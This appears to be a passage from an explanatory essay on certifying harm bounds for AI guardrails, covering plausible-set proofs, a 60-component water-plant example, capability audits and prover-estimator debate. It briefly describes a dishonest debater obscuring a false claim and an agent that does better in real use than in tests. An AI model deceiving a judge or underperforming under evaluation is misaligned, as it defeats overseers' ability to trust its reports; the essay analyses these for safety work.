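The developer could use a learned estimator to choose which theories to list. Nobody would have to trust the estimator, because the checker calculates the scores itself and a bad list can't make a false bound pass. A bad list can, however, make a true bound impossible to prove. If the estimator leaves out an important theory, the proof about unlisted theories has to account for it, and if the estimator adds an improbable one, the cutoff may fall and the proof may become harder.

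This would catch the error that has caused the most trouble so far. Suppose the network gives C a posterior of 0.005 instead of 0.01, or leaves it out, and the developer lists A and B and claims a bound of 0.02. With α at 0.01, the cutoff is 0.00099. C's score of 0.001 is above the cutoff and its probability of harm, 0.6, is above the claimed bound, so C is a counterexample and the claim has no valid proof. The network's amortization gap no longer affects whether an accepted bound is correct.

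A network could also help by looking for counterexamples before anyone spends computing time on a proof. In their paper on harm bounds, Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for cautious theories by sampling at a low or gradually falling "temperature", which concentrates the samples on the best candidates. A certificate doesn't require anyone to approximate the whole plausible set, but the same difficulty arises in proving that nothing dangerous is missing from the list.

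The same paper has a weaker bound that would also suit a certificate. It multiplies each theory's posterior by its probability of harm, takes the largest product, and divides that by δ times the true theory's prior. For the plant, with δ at 0.15, this is 0.006/0.05, or 0.12, while the plausible set gives a bound of 0.02 at about the same confidence. But the weaker bound has no cutoff that excludes theories, so if someone halves C's posterior, the bound only halves, to 0.06. With a long list of theories, the true theory's prior is so small that this bound can easily exceed 1, which makes it useless.

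### Why an average is harder to certify

To certify the *average* probability of harm, the developer would have to prove an upper limit on the total score of all the unlisted theories. Each score might be negligible, but there could be a great many of them. A million theories scoring 0.00000001 each have a total score of 0.01, more than B's. Upper limits on such sums probably have no short certificates in general. The verified checker in *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* comes closest to providing one.

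The plausible set ignores those million theories, which makes the bound easier to certify but can also make it misleading. If all of them predict certain harm, the average probability of harm rises from 0.0087 to about 0.1, but the bound with α at 0.05 stays at 0.02. The theorem behind the bound still holds, but it doesn't protect the regulator if the true theory is one of the million, because α is then far too high for that theory's prior. A regulator would be wise to also ask for an estimate of the average, even an uncertified one.

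### A plant with 60 components

Suppose the plant has 60 components, each independently faulty with probability 0.01. Each theory specifies which components are faulty, so there are 2⁶⁰ theories. The developer lists only the theory that no component is faulty and sets α to one in a million. Under that theory, the tap samples have probability 0.01.

Each fault divides a theory's prior by 99. No theory can give the samples a probability above 1, which is at most 100 times the probability the listed theory gives them. A theory with *k* faults can therefore reach the cutoff only if 99ᵏ is at most 100 million, so it can have at most four faults. Only 523,686 of the 2⁶⁰ combinations have four or fewer. The regulator could check the probability of harm under each of these without a solver. At one second each, that would take about six days on a single processor.

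If α is one in a million and the real plant has at most two faults, the theorem gives just over 98% confidence in the bound. With three faults, the true theory's prior is below α, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

The average is harder to bound, even here, because the combinations with five or more faults could together account for up to about 6% of the total score. Unless the developer examines them too, it can't prove the average probability of harm is below about 6%.

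With more data, the argument that no probability exceeds 1 soon becomes useless, because even a perfect theory of a fair coin gives any particular sequence of 100 tosses a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The developer would need a solver to show that no combination of more than a few faults fits the data well. Taking logarithms turns the product of fault probabilities into a sum, in which each fault subtracts about 4.595. The VeriPB proof format is designed for such sums, once someone multiplies the numbers by 1,000 and rounds them in the cautious direction. The developer would need a new proof whenever the data or the proposed action changed.

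Such a proof could still be enormous. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three requirements: a certificate must establish the claim in question, every true claim must have a certificate of limited length, and a single program must be able to check all the certificates in limited time. A proof system that allows certificates of any length may meet only the first requirement.

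Theories that leave details open make the problem harder, because scoring each one requires summing over those details. According to *Solving MAP Exactly using Systematic Search* (2012), deciding whether some complete explanation of the evidence is probable enough is NP-complete. If the explanation covers only some of the variables and the rest have to be summed out, the problem becomes NP^PP-complete. Roughly, testing each candidate can then be as hard as computing a posterior.

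### The closest published work

There seems to be no published proposal for a certificate of this kind, although only a brief search of preprints supports that statement.

The closest match is *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), which is about testing dangerous capabilities. It considers a harmful task with several milestones that an AI agent has to pass in order. An auditor starts the agent at each milestone a fixed number of times, and it fails every time. The paper then finds the highest risk under any success probabilities that are still plausible, meaning those that would produce only failures at least 2.5% of the time.

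After ten failures at each of four milestones, it is still plausible that the agent has an 8.8% chance of passing each one. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the auditor can certify that the risk of it completing the task stays at or below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted bound raises this limit to 185 attempts. An independent checker can verify the list of smaller bounds behind that result without relying on the program that produced it. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the limit is ten attempts.

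This method doesn't require anyone to guess the prior probability of the true theory. But it covers only one kind of theory, the chain of milestones, and it assumes that the agent never does better in real use than in the tests. The audit doesn't check that assumption. Suppose a hidden condition makes every attempt succeed in 10% of real campaigns and fail in the rest. Tests of single attempts would show a 10% success rate at each of two milestones, which suggests a 1% chance of passing both in two attempts, but the real chance would be 10%.

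*AI and World Models* (2026) is closer in purpose. It proposes an "Engineer AI" whose safety proofs are checked by non-AI methods before the system runs. It says verifying a chain of Bayesian inference requires integrating over many variables, for example by random sampling, with different methods as a cross-check. That would produce a good estimate, but a regulator couldn't check it the way a kernel checks a proof.

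### Would this work for Scientist AI?

The certificate requires theories that are formal objects, scores that a program can calculate, and a prior and dataset that the checker can read. The water plant examples meet all these conditions, but Scientist AI meets them partly at best.

In their July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues point out that "the posterior probability of this statement is below *b*" is a definite mathematical claim once the prior and data are fixed. This holds even if the statement is about something nobody can observe, such as a person's intentions. A proof could therefore exist in principle, but their design relies on a safety margin instead of a proof. If the Predictor's error is at most 0.005, an estimate of 0.0087 means the posterior probability is at most 0.0137. They leave measuring the error to future work.

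The theories are programs, so they are formal, but their variables stand for sentences in ordinary language, and there are too many variables for a theory to list all its equations. If any program can be a theory, some of the necessary proofs may not exist. For example, a certificate might need to prove that no program shorter than 1,000 bits produces the data and then predicts harm. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that a fixed set of axioms can prove claims of this kind only up to some limited length. Capping each program's running time would remove this obstacle but would still leave about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs to rule out.

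The Explainer works with partial theories. Their scores are also sums, but partial theories could still make a proof much shorter. If the developer can show that harm is improbable under *every* theory in which the meter is accurate, it can dismiss that whole group without calculating any of their scores.

Learned probabilities are a bigger problem. If a network estimates how well each theory explains the data, the checker can't calculate the true scores. If every estimated score is within a factor of *k* of the true one, the developer can allow for the error by dividing the cutoff by *k*², because the listed scores may be too high and the unlisted ones too low. If *k* is 2, the cutoff falls to a quarter of its previous value, which may be acceptable. But a 1% error per tap sample, always in the same direction, grows to a factor of about 21,000 over a thousand samples. The cutoff would then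 have to be about 440 million times lower, and the plausible set could include almost any theory.

A checker would also need the full dataset and an exact formula for the prior, which the July paper doesn't give. The July guardrail uses an average, so even a perfect certificate for the highest plausible risk would not cover the number the guardrail uses.

### Prover-estimator debate

When no formal proof is possible, a developer might use a structured debate between two AI systems. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier proposals for AI debate, in which one system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a person judges a small part of the dispute.

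Those proposals have a weakness called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Both debaters can quickly test the number and find that it isn't prime, so at least one of the ten claims is false. But neither can factor the number, so the honest debater can't tell which claim to dispute.

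In the new protocol, the honest debater only has to estimate probabilities. Each round works as follows:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. If those probabilities imply a different probability for the current claim, the prover gains points for having predicted the direction of the error, or loses them for getting it wrong.
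4. The prover picks one subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, human judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities. If one of the ten ranges contains a factor and nobody knows which, the estimator can give each claim a 90% probability of being true. The prover can't reliably pick a range where that estimate is badly wrong, so it gains little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than a dishonest prover can keep the prover's average gain small.

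However, an honest prover can also lose if its argument is fragile. The theorem requires *ρ-stability*, meaning that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most of them do has a ρ of 4. A July 2026 revision corrected this definition after three of the authors found an error in the original main theorem.

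A claim that no counterexample exists is about as fragile as an argument can be, because a single overlooked theory makes it false. If the prover keeps splitting the theories in half, ρ is 2 at every step, and the 523,686 combinations of faults take 19 rounds. The theorem then guarantees the honest prover an average payoff of only 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, and training would have to be sensitive to a difference that small. The regulator could much more easily check all the combinations directly.

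Debate is better suited to claims with several separate lines of evidence. The prover might argue that the meter can't be reading far too high because the pump's power use, the tank level and last month's calibration are all inconsistent with such an error. Even for these claims, debate guarantees only average behavior over many questions, so it doesn't give the regulator a file that settles the question about tonight's dose. The answer still depends on the person who judges the last step.

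### What the developer would still have to justify

Even a perfect certificate would assume that the true theory is among those considered. A good certificate needs a short, simple list of theories that is easy to search, but such a list is more likely to omit the true one. For example, the 60-component model has no theory in which someone delivers the wrong chemical.

The checker also can't detect whether the developer removed alarming tap samples before publishing the data. Bengio and colleagues' July guarantees don't cover this kind of manipulation, or a prior designed to steer the result. They also leave it to people to define harm, and say that a definition that could withstand strong optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

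The prior is the easiest of these to abuse openly. With α at 0.01, a developer could lower C's prior from 1/3 to 0.03 and split the rest equally between A and B. C would then fall below the cutoff, and the developer could produce a valid certificate for a harm bound of 0.02 instead of 0.6.

The regulator can at least see this number and replace it. If it thinks faults in the 60-component plant are five times as common as the developer assumed, it can change 0.01 to 0.05 in the formula. Combinations of up to six faults could then reach the cutoff. This would increase the number to check from 523,686 to about 56 million, and some of those combinations may be dangerous enough to raise the bound.
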